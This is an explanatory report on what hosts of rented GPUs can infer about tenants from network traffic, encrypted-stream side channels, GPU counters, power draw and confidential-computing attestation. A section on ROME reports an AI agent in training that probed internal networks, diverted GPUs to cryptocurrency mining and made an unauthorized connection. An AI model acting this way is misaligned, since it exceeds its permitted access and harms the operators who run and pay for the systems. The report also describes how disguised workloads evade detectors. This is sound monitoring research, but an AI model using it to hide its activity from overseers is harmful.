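Every packet that a tenant's container exchanges with the internet crosses hardware the host controls. A container normally has its own virtual network interface. The host's kernel passes packets between that interface and the machine's network card, and the host's router forwards them to and from the internet. A host with root access can record the packets with tcpdump, a standard capture tool, without opening the container's files or memory, and the tenant has no practical way to notice.

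A host that records traffic at a container's own interface captures only that tenant's packets. At the router, the host has to separate the tenants' traffic by port number, because they usually share one address. Full recordings of a busy machine would soon fill a disk, but a host can instead keep a short record of each connection, with its addresses, start time, duration and number of bytes.

### What encryption leaves visible

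Most internet connections now use TLS, the encryption behind web addresses that start with "https". With TLS, someone who only handles the packets can't see passwords, prompts or the exact page a program requests, although root on the host can sometimes read the data before the program encrypts it. IP addresses and port numbers stay visible because the network needs them to deliver the packets. An IP address may point to a particular company, but large delivery networks such as Cloudflare's put many unrelated websites behind the same addresses. Port numbers suggest the type of service. Port 443 is usually used for encrypted web traffic and port 22 for remote terminals.

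Domain names are often more informative than IP addresses. Before a program connects to a website, it looks up the site's IP address in the Domain Name System (DNS), and ordinary DNS queries are unencrypted. On an Akash cluster, they usually go first to Kubernetes' own DNS server, which the host runs and can set to log every name. The log might show one tenant looking up Hugging Face, an online library of models and datasets, and then nothing for six hours. Another tenant might look up OpenAI's model service, a search engine and thirty unrelated websites within an hour. Programs can encrypt their DNS queries, but someone usually has to set that up.

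The first message of a TLS connection generally repeats the server's name in readable text, so that a machine hosting many websites can choose the right certificate. A newer extension, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the name, but only if both the program and the website support it.

Timing and volume remain visible too. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, express the relationship between the original data and its encrypted form as:

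size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

Encryption adds only a small, fixed amount to a message's length, so a host that measures an encrypted message knows almost exactly how long the original was. A tenant can hide the names and addresses of the sites a container visits by sending all its traffic through a virtual private network (VPN). The host then sees a single encrypted connection to the VPN company, but can still measure how much data passes through it and when.

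Some traffic is unencrypted. Ollama's server, for example, uses plain HTTP unless the tenant puts an encrypting proxy in front of it, so a host can read prompts and answers directly from the packets. Connections between a tenant's own containers, such as a web application and its database, are often unencrypted too. The data that GPUs on different machines exchange during training is also often unencrypted, but it consists of numbers that are hard to interpret.

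### Where encryption ends on Akash

Visitors can normally reach a tenant's web service on Akash over HTTPS, at an address under the host's domain. The padlock in a visitor's browser means that the connection is encrypted as far as the program that holds the private key for the site's certificate. On Akash, that program is the host's gateway, which receives web requests and forwards each one to the right container.

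Akash Network's *Gateway API migration (with cert-manager)* instructs hosts to install a gateway on ports 80 and 443 of their machines. The host obtains a wildcard certificate, which covers all the tenant addresses under its domain, and stores it where the gateway can use it. Akash Network's *TLS Migration to Gateway API* instructs hosts to create the certificate and then turn on HTTPS at the gateway. According to Kubernetes' *TLS Configuration*, HTTPS on this type of gateway defaults to "Terminate" mode, in which the gateway decrypts each request before forwarding it.

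Akash's earlier setup worked similarly. Akash Network's *tls termination of akash deployment* explains that when a tenant opened port 80, the port for unencrypted web traffic, the host's software automatically also accepted encrypted connections on port 443. The tenant's program did not have to handle encryption, so the host's software must have decrypted the requests.

In Akash Network's routine setup, the host's gateway decrypts requests to the services published through it, so the host can read them. For an inference server, the host can see the prompts, the visitors' IP addresses and any API keys they send, as well as the answers, which return through the same gateway. Web gateways commonly log the time, path and size of each request but not its body, which usually contains the prompt. To record prompts, the host would have to change the logging or run tcpdump between the gateway and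 the container. Encrypting the container's memory would not protect text that the gateway has already decrypted.

Using a custom domain does not necessarily keep the host out. Akash Network's *How to Use a Custom Domain with Your Akash Deployment* gives tenants two ways to set up HTTPS:

- **Cloudflare in front of the deployment.** Cloudflare decrypts each request, encrypts it again and sends it to the host. In the setup that Akash Network's older guide recommends, the host's gateway then decrypts it a second time, so both Cloudflare and the host can read it.
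- **An encrypting web server, such as Caddy, inside the container.** Encryption could then end in the container, but the guide does not explain whether the gateway, which also uses port 443, would pass the traffic through unopened. Even if it did, root could copy the private key from the container and use it to impersonate the service.

Akash Network's *Custom Domain Certificates*, a draft proposal from 2025, would have the host's software automatically obtain certificates for tenants' own domains. The software would prove control of a domain by answering a web request sent to that domain, which on Akash arrives at the host's gateway. A host could use the same procedure to get a valid certificate for a tenant's domain without the tenant's help.

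On Vast.ai, encryption depends mainly on the program that the tenant runs behind each port.

### What common workloads look like

Different workloads tend to produce different traffic, but ordinary jobs can resemble each of them:

| Workload | Typical traffic | Another job that could look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Training on one machine | A large download, then hours of little traffic, with occasional uploads | Running a model on a large stored file of prompts |
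| Inference server | A large download, then many short inbound requests and streamed replies | Another web service that sends its output in small pieces |
| Agent loop with a remote model | Repeated calls to a model service, mixed with connections to varied websites | A program that collects web pages and has a model summarize them |
| Agent loop with a local model | A large download, then connections to varied websites | A web scraper that uses no language model |

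The first download can be large but brief. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 GB at two bytes per weight, which a 1 gigabit per second connection can download in a little over two minutes. A training job may then use the network very little, because the data and the calculations are on the machine. If the program reports its progress to an online dashboard, the host sees small messages at regular intervals. Each backup of the weights to another location produces a large upload. Some tenants stream their training data instead of storing it, which produces a steady download. Training across several machines produces heavy traffic between them throughout the job.

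An inference server behind an office chatbot might be busy on weekday mornings and quiet on Sundays. Each request is usually short, and the answer comes back as a stream of small packets. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports typical gaps of about 19 to 52 milliseconds between those packets, depending on the model.

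Suppose a tenant in the loop-only layout has an agent fix a bug. The loop sends the task to a remote model service, gets a short reply and downloads the code from a repository. It then sends several files to the model, installs a software package, runs a test inside the container and sends the model the results. The uploads tend to grow because the loop sends the whole record each time, although some services store the record themselves. In the model-only layout, the host is at the other end of this exchange and sees one address sending increasingly long prompts.

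The tools an agent uses affect the timing of its traffic. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recorded encrypted traffic between users and online agent services. A web search produced one burst during retrieval and another during the summary. Image generation began with a text description, followed by a pause and then a large burst, while traffic from a conversation without tools was fairly even. A host would see this kind of traffic if its tenant offered an agent to the public, but a private agent may have no users connecting to it.

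### Guessing content from encrypted traffic

Many model services send each token to the user as soon as the model produces it. TLS encryption doesn't hide the size of the data, so the packets can reveal the length of each token. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to propose sentences that fit the observed lengths. The attack reconstructed 27% of responses and identified the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unapproved AI agents on their computers.

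In Whisper Leak, McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tried to recognize a topic without reconstructing any text. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models from major providers, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the encrypted replies and trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the packets, keeping 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

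The researchers used a score that rewards a classifier for finding the target conversations without flagging others, where 100% is perfect. In their results table, the best classifier scored 98% or more on 13 of the 28 models, though their text gives the number as 17. The lowest score was 71.2%. Packet sizes were usually enough, and timing alone gave much weaker results.

McDonald and Bar Or also project that, if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, an observer could find 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms for 17 models. They advise caution with these projections, and their experiment had too few unrelated questions to establish that there would be no false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags one unrelated conversation in 12,000 could raise no false alarms on a set of 11,716. If one conversation in 10,000 were a target, that classifier would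 raise about four false alarms for every correct one, even if it found 20% of the targets.

McDonald and Bar Or began informing providers in June 2025 and published in November. OpenAI and xAI responded with fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to make changes or did not reply. Security Affairs' *AI chat privacy at risk* reports that OpenAI and Microsoft added a field of random text to each piece of a streamed answer, and that Mistral added a similar field called "p". In a test on one of Microsoft's hosted models, the random text reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. The researchers consider the remaining risk impractical to exploit with current methods.

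Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already sending several tokens at a time, probably to reduce the number of messages. Grouping tokens hides their individual lengths but did not fully prevent the attack. A tenant who runs an inference server has to add such protections separately, but they would not help against a host whose gateway decrypts the answers.

Some methods of speeding up a model also create clues in its network traffic. In speculative decoding, the system guesses several tokens ahead and keeps the correct guesses, so predictable text arrives in larger groups. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) quotes a study in which attackers used these patterns to identify users' prompts. When the models' answers varied most, accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6% across four versions of speculative decoding, compared with 2% for random guessing.

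Other researchers have tried to identify the model or the agent. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models. Their classifier identified the correct model about 96% of the time and could distinguish two models built on the same base. In a related test, adding instructions around the prompts reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. Zhang and colleagues distinguished 50 agent services with 86.7% accuracy and five kinds of agent behaviour, such as web search, with 94.1% accuracy.

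Pouryousef and colleagues also ran teams of two to five agents on ten kinds of task, including fixing bugs, analysing contracts and answering medical questions. A classifier given the encrypted traffic between the agents and their model identified the kind of task with about 85% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 90.7%. The sizes of the agents' messages to the model were among the best clues. With only one agent's traffic, accuracy was 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team was organized. Accuracy fell to 52% when the researchers trained the classifier on teams organized one way and tested it on teams organized another.

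The experiment's conditions favoured the classifier because all the agents used the same small model on the researchers' own server, and the classifier chose from ten tasks it already knew. Every recording came from an agent team, so the results do not show how well a classifier could pick out an agent among training jobs, web scrapers and chatbots.

*Detecting Shadow AI* lists the practical drawbacks of this approach. An observer needs a place to capture the traffic and a trained classifier for each agent and provider, and gets only a probable answer that does not identify the process or user responsible. A marketplace host can already capture the traffic and match each connection to a container, but it would still need the classifiers, which could become outdated if providers change their streaming. For most hosts, a DNS query log would reveal more with much less work.

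### The firewall alerts during ROME's training

Network monitoring helped uncover unexpected behaviour by ROME, an AI agent that its developers were training on Alibaba Cloud. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME as an open-source model for programming and other multi-step tasks. Part of its training used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted tasks by running commands and code in sandboxes, a scoring system rated the attempts, and the training program adjusted the model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Rules in the sandbox system restricted each sandbox's outgoing connections.

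Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security-policy violations from a development team's training servers. Some alerts concerned attempts to probe or reach resources on the internal network, and others concerned traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated the alerts as an ordinary security incident and considered causes such as misconfigured network restrictions or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs.

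The team then compared the times of the alerts with its system measurements and training records. The unusual traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes when the agent was using tools and running code. In the model's logs, the team saw that the agent had started the actions that led to the traffic, although they were neither requested in its tasks nor needed to complete them. The team also found that the agent had diverted GPU capacity to mining and, in one instance, had made an unauthorized connection to an outside address. The team later trained the model on examples of completing tasks safely when a risky shortcut was available.

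The firewall detected suspicious connections but did not identify an AI agent as the cause. The team first suspected more familiar causes, then used the agent's logs to trace the connections to it. An intruder who had installed mining software on the servers could have set off similar alerts. The only account comes from ROME's developers, who do not report the number of alerts or the amount of mining.

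A host with a few machines at home or in a small office would be less likely to receive such a warning. A cloud company's managed firewall checks traffic against rules that specialists maintain and alerts the customer to violations. An ordinary router forwards outgoing connections with few checks and may keep little record of them. A host could install Suricata, a free program that compares traffic with published rules, including some that detect mining, but would have to maintain it and deal with the alerts.

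The ROME developers also knew what their servers were supposed to be doing, so they could recognize mining as abnormal. A marketplace host usually does not know what a tenant's workload should be, and the tenant may have rented the GPU to mine. The host would also have to search the tenant's container for the agent's logs. If Suricata reported a connection to a mining service, the host would most likely assume the tenant was mining deliberately.

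## What GPU counters and power draw reveal

Training a model, answering prompts and mining cryptocurrency can all keep a GPU busy, but each produces a different pattern of activity over time. A host can observe this pattern through the GPU driver's readings or by measuring the machine's power draw. These measurements contain none of the tenant's text, files or weights, but in experiments researchers have used them to tell quite reliably whether a GPU was training a model.

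### What the driver reports

NVIDIA's driver comes with a software library called NVML, which supplies the figures that `nvidia-smi` displays. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of its readings once a second:

- GPU utilization and memory utilization, which show how much of the time the GPU was running work and how much of the time it was reading or writing its memory
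- the amount of GPU memory in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- the data sent to and received from the rest of the computer

All NVIDIA GPUs since the Pascal generation of 2016 provide these readings. The host can collect them without opening the container or measurably slowing the tenant's job. A day of readings for one GPU is fewer than 800,000 numbers, or a few megabytes. On Vast.ai, each GPU has only one tenant at a time, so the host can match every reading to a tenant.

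*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that utilization measures the share of time the GPU was running something, regardless of how much work it did. A GPU that spends much of its time waiting for data from its memory can therefore show 100%. Power draw can help the host detect this, since a GPU that is waiting generally uses less electricity than one that is calculating.

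### Why training and inference leave different traces

Each step of training consists of a forward pass through the model, a backward pass that traces the error to individual weights, and the weight update. Inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, so for each token:

training ≈ 1 forward pass + 2 for the backward pass = 3 × inference

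A host can't use this ratio directly because it doesn't know how many tokens the GPU has processed. A training job that handles 1,000 tokens a second does roughly as much calculation as a chatbot server that handles 3,000 with the same model. Timing is more useful because a training job repeats the same cycle, often for hours, and the weight update in each cycle causes a brief, recognizable drop in power. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) attributes this drop to the speed of the GPU's memory, which limits the update and leaves the processor with less to do. When several GPUs train one model together, they also stop to exchange results, and all of them must wait for the slowest.

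On an inference server, GPU activity depends instead on user requests. For each request, the model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of calculation at once. It then generates the answer token by token, and memory speed limits how fast it can do this. When there are few users, the GPU works in bursts with idle gaps between them, but these gaps close as more users arrive and the server combines their requests into batches.

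Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure*, recorded power ten times a second on machines with four NVIDIA H100 GPUs each. *Minos* (2026) compares a language model with a scientific program on an AMD GPU, the MI300X. The recordings differ clearly:

| Workload | Hardware | Power over time |
|---|---|---|
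| Fine-tuning (further training) of Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 2 to 16 machines with H100s | About three minutes of loading, then rapid swings with short periods of low activity |
| Training the image generator Stable Diffusion | 16 machines with H100s | Swings between about 12 and 48 kilowatts, especially while the program tests the model |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights, answering a steady stream of requests | 1 machine with H100s | Levels off near 2.8 kilowatts at 25 requests a second, with sudden drops |
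| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights, inference | 1 AMD MI300X | Spikes above the GPU's rated limit throughout |
| LSMS, a scientific program | 1 AMD MI300X | Near idle most of the time, with occasional large spikes |

In the third row, adding users barely changes the server's power draw once it is busy enough, so a host can learn only so much about a tenant's business. Idle GPUs are easy to recognize, since an idle H100 in these tests used about 73 watts and a fully loaded one almost 700.

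Heavy inference can look a lot like training if the host considers only the average load. Rahman and Tajdari calculated the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic for 286 non-training setups on an H100, and 101 of them fell within the range for training. They concluded that a detector has to look at how the readings change over time.

### A classifier for the nine readings

Rahman and Tajdari built such a detector to test whether a cloud company or a regulator could recognize training without seeing the customer's data. In one of their scenarios, which closely resembles a marketplace rental, the tenant controls the software in the rental and the host controls the operating system and hardware.

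The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU. Training accounted for 867 runs, ranging from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion weights. They disguised the training in 421 of these. Another 352 runs were inference, mostly with language models. The remaining 185 included scientific calculations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs.

The researchers cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each. These include average power, the change in memory use, and how closely the power draw resembles its own values 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds earlier, which helps to reveal repeating cycles. They trained a random forest of 400 decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no questions to the features and votes on whether the window contains training. To test the forest, they split the runs into five groups,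 trained on four and tested on the fifth, so that windows from one run never appeared in both the training and test data.

The classifier labeled 98.2% of windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of the windows that contained training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of those that didn't. Accuracy was almost the same, at 98.15%, with windows of only five seconds.

A false-positive rate of 3.06% could still be a nuisance for a host that runs the classifier all day. An hour contains 120 windows of 30 seconds, so an inference server would produce nearly four false flags an hour if the errors were evenly spread. They probably aren't, because some programs resemble training more than others. One tenant might set off flags constantly while most never do. The host could ignore isolated flags or raise the classifier's threshold, but it would then miss more training. If training were rare among its tenants, a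 large share of the remaining flags could still be false.

The classifier's performance also depends on how familiar the tenant's job is. It made no errors on new, undisguised runs when its training data included the same GPU model. A version trained only on undisguised jobs averaged 97.6% when the researchers tested it on a workload they had left out of its training. The second test is closer to a marketplace host's situation, since new tenants bring programs that nobody has recorded.

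Rahman and Tajdari also note that they didn't test large data-processing jobs or inference servers with many users at once, and tenants could well rent GPUs for either. Their runs were short, averaging a little under three minutes each in an experiment that took about 65 hours. A real training job may run for days and stop occasionally to load data, test the model or save its weights, and the classifier would have to handle all of that.

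### The problem with consumer cards

Many independent hosts rent out gaming cards, but only three of the nine GPU models in the study were consumer products: the RTX 4050 for laptops, the RTX 5080 and the RTX 5090. The other six were data-centre GPUs such as the A100, H100 and B200.

Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on one GPU model and tested it on each of the others to see whether it would still work. Accuracy stayed above 90% between data-centre cards. Classifiers trained on a consumer card did much worse on data-centre cards, often scoring below 50%, when random guessing would score about 50%. Transfer between different consumer cards was also weaker than between data-centre cards.

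This is probably partly because the same reading can mean different things on different cards. For example, 5 GB of memory in use would nearly fill an RTX 4050, which has 6 GB, but leave a B200, which has 192 GB, almost empty. A host that trained a classifier on recordings of its own jobs on a gaming card could not rely on it after buying an H100. The researchers call transfer between consumer and data-center cards irrelevant to governance because proposed rules on AI computing generally don't cover consumer hardware, but a marketplace host may well own both.

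Training on a variety of cards largely solved the problem. When the researchers trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was above 99% for every model, including the three consumer cards. On the RTX 4050, the classifier trained on the other eight models scored 100%, while one trained and tested on that card alone scored 95.1%. A small host would therefore do better with the classifier that Rahman and Tajdari have released than with one it trained on its own machine. The host would need a script to record the readings and some familiarity with Python, but no special equipment.

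The result for unfamiliar cards needs some caution. Many of the workloads ran on several GPU models, so the classifier had probably been trained on much of the test work from other hardware. The study also didn't include the RTX 3090, the RTX 4090 or any AMD card. A host with those cards could test the classifier on a few jobs of its own, whose correct labels the host already knows, before relying on it for tenants' jobs.

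### Profiling each piece of GPU work

A GPU does its work in short routines called kernels, which are unrelated to the operating system's kernel. A profiler can record what happens inside each routine in much more detail than the driver's once-a-second readings provide.

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of profiling to check which model a GPU is running. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it reads 24 counters for each routine and identifies inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 98.2% above, because Wave distinguishes between kinds of inference, while the other classifier only separates training from everything else.

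The code page for sept-usc's *Wave* lists the RTX 4090 and RTX 5080 among the GPUs tested, so some small hosts already have suitable hardware. But Wave depends on Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA debugging tool. Rahman and Tajdari put the tool's overhead at 1,200% to 5,300%, so a ten-minute job would take between two and nine hours. No paying tenant would put up with that for long, and a host would have trouble explaining it. The eBPF tools for GPUs add far less overhead, but their timings reveal much less than Wave's counters.

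### Measuring the electricity

The machine's owner can falsify what the driver reports, so researchers who want to check whether companies comply with future AI rules have looked for signals that an inspector could measure independently. A marketplace host has no such reason to distrust its own driver. Outside measurements would help it mainly when the driver's readings are missing, for instance because a virtual machine controls the whole GPU or an encrypted mode has disabled the counters.

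#### A smart plug

Rahman and Tajdari used the cheapest instrument in these studies. They connected a desktop computer with an RTX 5080 to the wall through a household smart plug, which measured the computer's power once a second during 49 workloads. For the workloads without any disguise, they found:

wall power ≈ 0.97 × GPU power + 76 watts

Each extra watt the driver reported added about one watt at the wall, and the rest of the computer used about 76 watts. Individual readings typically differed from this estimate by 38 watts. The plug also measured the power used by the computer's CPU, which the GPU readings don't cover.

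Any host could buy such a plug, but the researchers used it to check the driver's power figures and did not report how well a classifier would work with the plug's readings alone. On a machine with several tenants, the plug would measure only the tenants' combined power draw.

#### A current probe on the GPU's cables

Gargiulo and Kulp measured a single GPU much more closely. They clamped a current sensor called a Rogowski probe around the cables that supply extra power to an NVIDIA H200 data-centre GPU, and recorded the signal 10 million times a second for five seconds at a time.

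The researchers collected 930 of these traces. The AI workloads ran inference and three kinds of training on each of 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. Another 25 workloads, including an idle GPU, did not involve AI. A random forest first classified each trace as AI or non-AI, then classified the AI traces as training or inference. On models that were not in its training data, it picked the correct one of the three categories 97% of the time.

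A host could manage with slower measuring equipment. Most of the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles a second, and accuracy barely changed when the researchers kept only one measurement in 256. That left about 39,000 measurements a second, close to the rate of an ordinary audio recording.

The experiment was more controlled than a rental would be. Each workload ran continuously, and the researchers made sure that every training trace contained at least one complete weight update. A real job may go longer than five seconds between updates, so a short recording could miss the update, which is the most recognizable part of training. All the traces came from one H200, and Gargiulo and Kulp say they still have to establish whether the method works on other GPUs.

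A small host could do this with some effort. It can open its own machine, but it would need a probe for each GPU it wanted to watch separately, an instrument to digitize the signal, and enough electrical knowledge to install them safely. If it could still read the driver, it would get similar accuracy without the extra equipment.

Deliberately disguising training made it harder to detect. In the hardest cases, Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to 43%, and Gargiulo and Kulp's fell to between 48% and 88%. Gargiulo and Kulp raised theirs to at least 98% with an additional check. Both teams caught most other disguised training.

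#### Comparing the current with a declared workload

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the work that a GPU's operator had declared and looked for anything that differed from it, instead of teaching a detector what training looks like. He collected 23.4 hours of recordings with a similar probe on one H200, using a small language model of 168 million weights.

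The declared work consisted of processing prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The detector learned only from recordings of these three activities, and raised an alarm when at least three of five successive windows differed too much from them. During a day of testing, it detected all 188 periods of undeclared training that counted towards the result, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

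That false-alarm result is weaker than it looks, because the GPU was idle for more than eight of those hours. The test included less than half an hour of answer generation. The detector raised no alarms in that time, but the test was too short to rule out a true rate as high as about six an hour.

The detector also needs a thorough set of reference recordings. In a side test, a reference taken from about four minutes of one job flagged 29% of the same job's windows on other days. When Kimpson left prompt processing out of the reference, the detector flagged all prompt processing. With another incomplete reference, the detector raised no alarms and missed all 188 periods of training.

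A marketplace host with the same equipment would also usually have no declaration to check against, because tenants don't normally promise to run only one kind of work. The host could record a tenant's server for several days and use that instead. An alarm would then mean that something had changed, but a new model or an unusually long prompt might be enough to cause one. Kimpson found that undeclared training and work unrelated to AI received similar scores, so the host couldn't tell from an alarm which of them had started.

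#### The power supply of a whole data centre

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a meter on a building's power supply could reveal a large training job. They had no power measurements from a facility with many GPUs, so they simulated them from published descriptions. In the simulation, the GPUs alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the building's power draw rise and fall at the same rate. That rate varies as conditions change, and their detector tracks it through five-minute recordings.

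When nobody was trying to hide the training, the detector found at least 96% of it, with its threshold set to allow false alarms in 1% of recordings without a main training job. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the rate of the smart plug described above, detection fell to 33%.

A faster meter probably wouldn't be enough for a small host. The beat is strong in a data centre because many GPUs pause together. When Kimpson and colleagues measured a real A100 working alone, the beat was only a few watts out of about 370, or 0.4%. The card's own power management also produced a cycle of two to three seconds, unrelated to training. Even in a large facility, the detector responds to a regular beat rather than to training itself, and the researchers expect that some batch inference could produce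 a similar one.

### No category for agents

None of these classifiers has a category for AI agents. Rahman and Tajdari sort work into training, inference and everything else, as do Gargiulo and Kulp. Wave distinguishes kinds of inference, Kimpson's detector separates declared work from undeclared work, and the data-centre detector looks for a periodic pattern. Vercellino and colleagues mention that agent software makes demand on computers more variable, but they didn't measure any.

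If a tenant ran an agent and its model in one container, the GPU would be busy while the model wrote its next instruction and idle while the agent loaded a web page or ran a test. A classifier would be right to label this workload inference, but the same label would fit a chatbot whose only user stops to read each answer. If the container ran only the agent loop, a GPU in the machine might stay idle, and the classifier would put the workload in the same category as mining and video rendering. If an agent started to fine-tune a model, the correct label would be training, as it would be for a student doing the same thing by hand.

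Existing classifiers could also mislabel an agent's work, because its growing record can give the GPU a lot of text to process before each answer. Kimpson recorded a model processing prompts and tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on the recordings. The classifier trained only on undisguised work labelled 2.4% of the recorded windows as training, while the one also trained on disguised jobs labelled all of them as training.

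## What confidential computing hides and what still shows

Confidential computing removes much of the access that root gives a host. It runs the tenant's software in a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the host's operating system can't read. Akash Network explained why it wanted this in AEP-65, a 2025 proposal. Most customers of the large clouds trust the company that runs the machines, but Akash's machines belong to dozens or even hundreds of separate owners. Akash Network's *Confidential Compute via Kata Containers* (AEP-83) describes how an encrypted rental works and lists a completion date of July 17, 2026.

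### An encrypted rental on Akash

The tenant adds one line to the deployment description, either `tee: cpu` or `tee: cpu-gpu`. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected space. The `cpu` setting encrypts the virtual machine's ordinary memory, and `cpu-gpu` also protects the work on the GPU. The tenant does not choose between the two supported technologies, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, so hosts with either can bid.

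Akash's software turns that line into a requirement in the order, and only hosts that advertise the feature can bid. Before a host advertises it, the host's software checks that Kata Containers is installed, that the processor's encryption is on and, for `cpu-gpu`, that the GPU is in confidential mode. Any host that reads the order learns that this tenant wants encryption.

The winning host receives the manifest as usual and uses Kata to start the encrypted virtual machine. Software inside the machine downloads the image and unpacks it in encrypted memory, where anything the container writes later also stays. Akash Network warns tenants that a 10 GB compressed image can expand to 20 or 30 GB, so they have to request enough memory for the image, their programs and any model they download. The host therefore learns more from the memory request than it would on an ordinary lease, because the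 request is a rough upper limit on the combined size of the tenant's software and model files.

If the tenant has asked for a protected GPU, the host attaches a whole card to the virtual machine before the containers start. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the virtual machine, sets up a shared key with the GPU and encrypts the data that passes between them. On Hopper cards, such as the H100 and H200, this data goes through a buffer in ordinary memory, where the host can read it only in encrypted form. The extra work limits transfers to about 4 GB a second, so a 16 GB model takes at least four seconds to load. The GPU decrypts the data before working on it. The GPU's own memory is unencrypted, but tapping it would be very hard because it sits in the same package as the chip.

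Akash's software adds a small second container, the attestation sidecar, to the virtual machine to supply evidence that the encryption is real.

### What a signed report proves

The host controls what it tells the tenant about its machine, so the tenant needs evidence from the hardware itself. Attestation provides it in four steps:

1. The tenant sends the host a random 64-byte number.
2. The host passes the number to the sidecar, which requests a report from the processor. The processor signs a report that contains the number and hashes of the software that started the virtual machine.
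3. For a `cpu-gpu` deployment, the sidecar adds a signed report from each GPU.
4. The host returns the reports, and the tenant checks the signatures, the random number and the hashes.

The random number prevents the host from sending an old report, and any change to the report would invalidate its signature. The hashes reveal whether the host has altered the virtual machine's system software. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, describe how Intel's processors record each piece of software as it loads:

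new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ measurement)

SHA-384 is a hash function, and ‖ means the processor joins the two pieces of data before hashing them. Software can only add to this record, so a host that loads a modified kernel can't restore the value the tenant expects.

A valid report may still not cover the tenant's own program. According to Wang and colleagues, the standard Kubernetes system for this purpose, Confidential Containers, measures the virtual machine's operating system but not the container image or its settings. Akash, whose design is similar, tells tenants in its specification to check the launch measurement and firmware version but does not mention the image. Unless some other control prevents it, a host could start a different image in a genuine encrypted machine and still return a valid report. The host also chooses the sidecar's image in its own settings, and the sidecar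 has root privileges inside the virtual machine.

Wang and colleagues work at OPPO, a phone maker, and Phala, which develops the confidential-computing software their system builds on. Their system hashes the pod's full description, including its images, environment variables and commands, and adds the hash to the signed report. A tenant can calculate the same hash and compare the two.

None of this helps a tenant who doesn't check the attestation report. Akash Network's *Confidential Compute (TEE) Support* warns that Akash's command-line tool fetches the report but does not verify its signature, certificates or measurements. The tenant has to send the report to a separate verifier, such as NVIDIA's or Intel's online service.

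A host could leave the GPU in developer mode, which encrypts the data but keeps the performance counters readable. In full confidential mode, the GPU does not run work until it has passed a check or the user has marked it as ready. In developer mode, it is ready from the start, so the tenant's program would run normally. NVIDIA (2025) states in its release notes that a GPU in developer mode fails attestation, but only a tenant who requests and verifies the GPU's report would discover the mode.

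### What the host can still see

*Confidential Compute Comes to Akash*, Osuri's launch announcement, demonstrates the feature with the Ollama deployment described earlier. Osuri asks the model which continent the USA is in and writes that the machine's operator could not see the weights, the prompt or the answer in memory. But the example uses plain HTTP, so the prompt and the answer are readable in the network traffic. Osuri acknowledges that the demonstration does not perform attestation.

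To keep traffic private, the encryption has to end inside the virtual machine. Akash's sidecar can help a tenant check this by including the connection's public key in the signed report:

report data = SHA-512(public key ‖ random number)

If the result matches the key on the tenant's connection, that connection ends inside the virtual machine rather than at the host's gateway. The check covers only the connection to the sidecar, so the tenant still has to set up encryption for its own service.

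The host can also still read the manifest, including any password in an environment variable, because its Kubernetes software needs the manifest to start the virtual machine. A careful tenant would start the container without secrets, verify the attestation report, and only then send the secrets over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine.

The host can also examine the container image. Encrypted deployments on Akash can't yet use private registries, so the image has to be public and the host can download the same copy. A company that wants to protect its own model has to leave the weights out of the image and fetch them after the container starts.

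Logs may also leak information to the host. Akash Network's guide tells hosts to run `kubectl logs` on the sidecar when attestation fails, so printed output can evidently leave the encrypted machine. The host can probably read the tenant's own logs this way too. Wang and colleagues' system by default blocks the host from reading logs and from running commands inside a container. Akash's specification describes no such block.

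This is how an ordinary Akash container compares with a properly attested `cpu-gpu` deployment:

| Channel | Ordinary container | Encrypted deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Lease and wallet history | Public | Public |
| Processors, memory and GPUs requested | Visible | Visible, along with the request for encryption |
| Image name, start command and environment variables in the manifest | Readable | Readable |
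| Files in the image | On the host's disk | Not on the host's disk, but the host can download the same image |
| Files created or downloaded later | Readable | Hidden |
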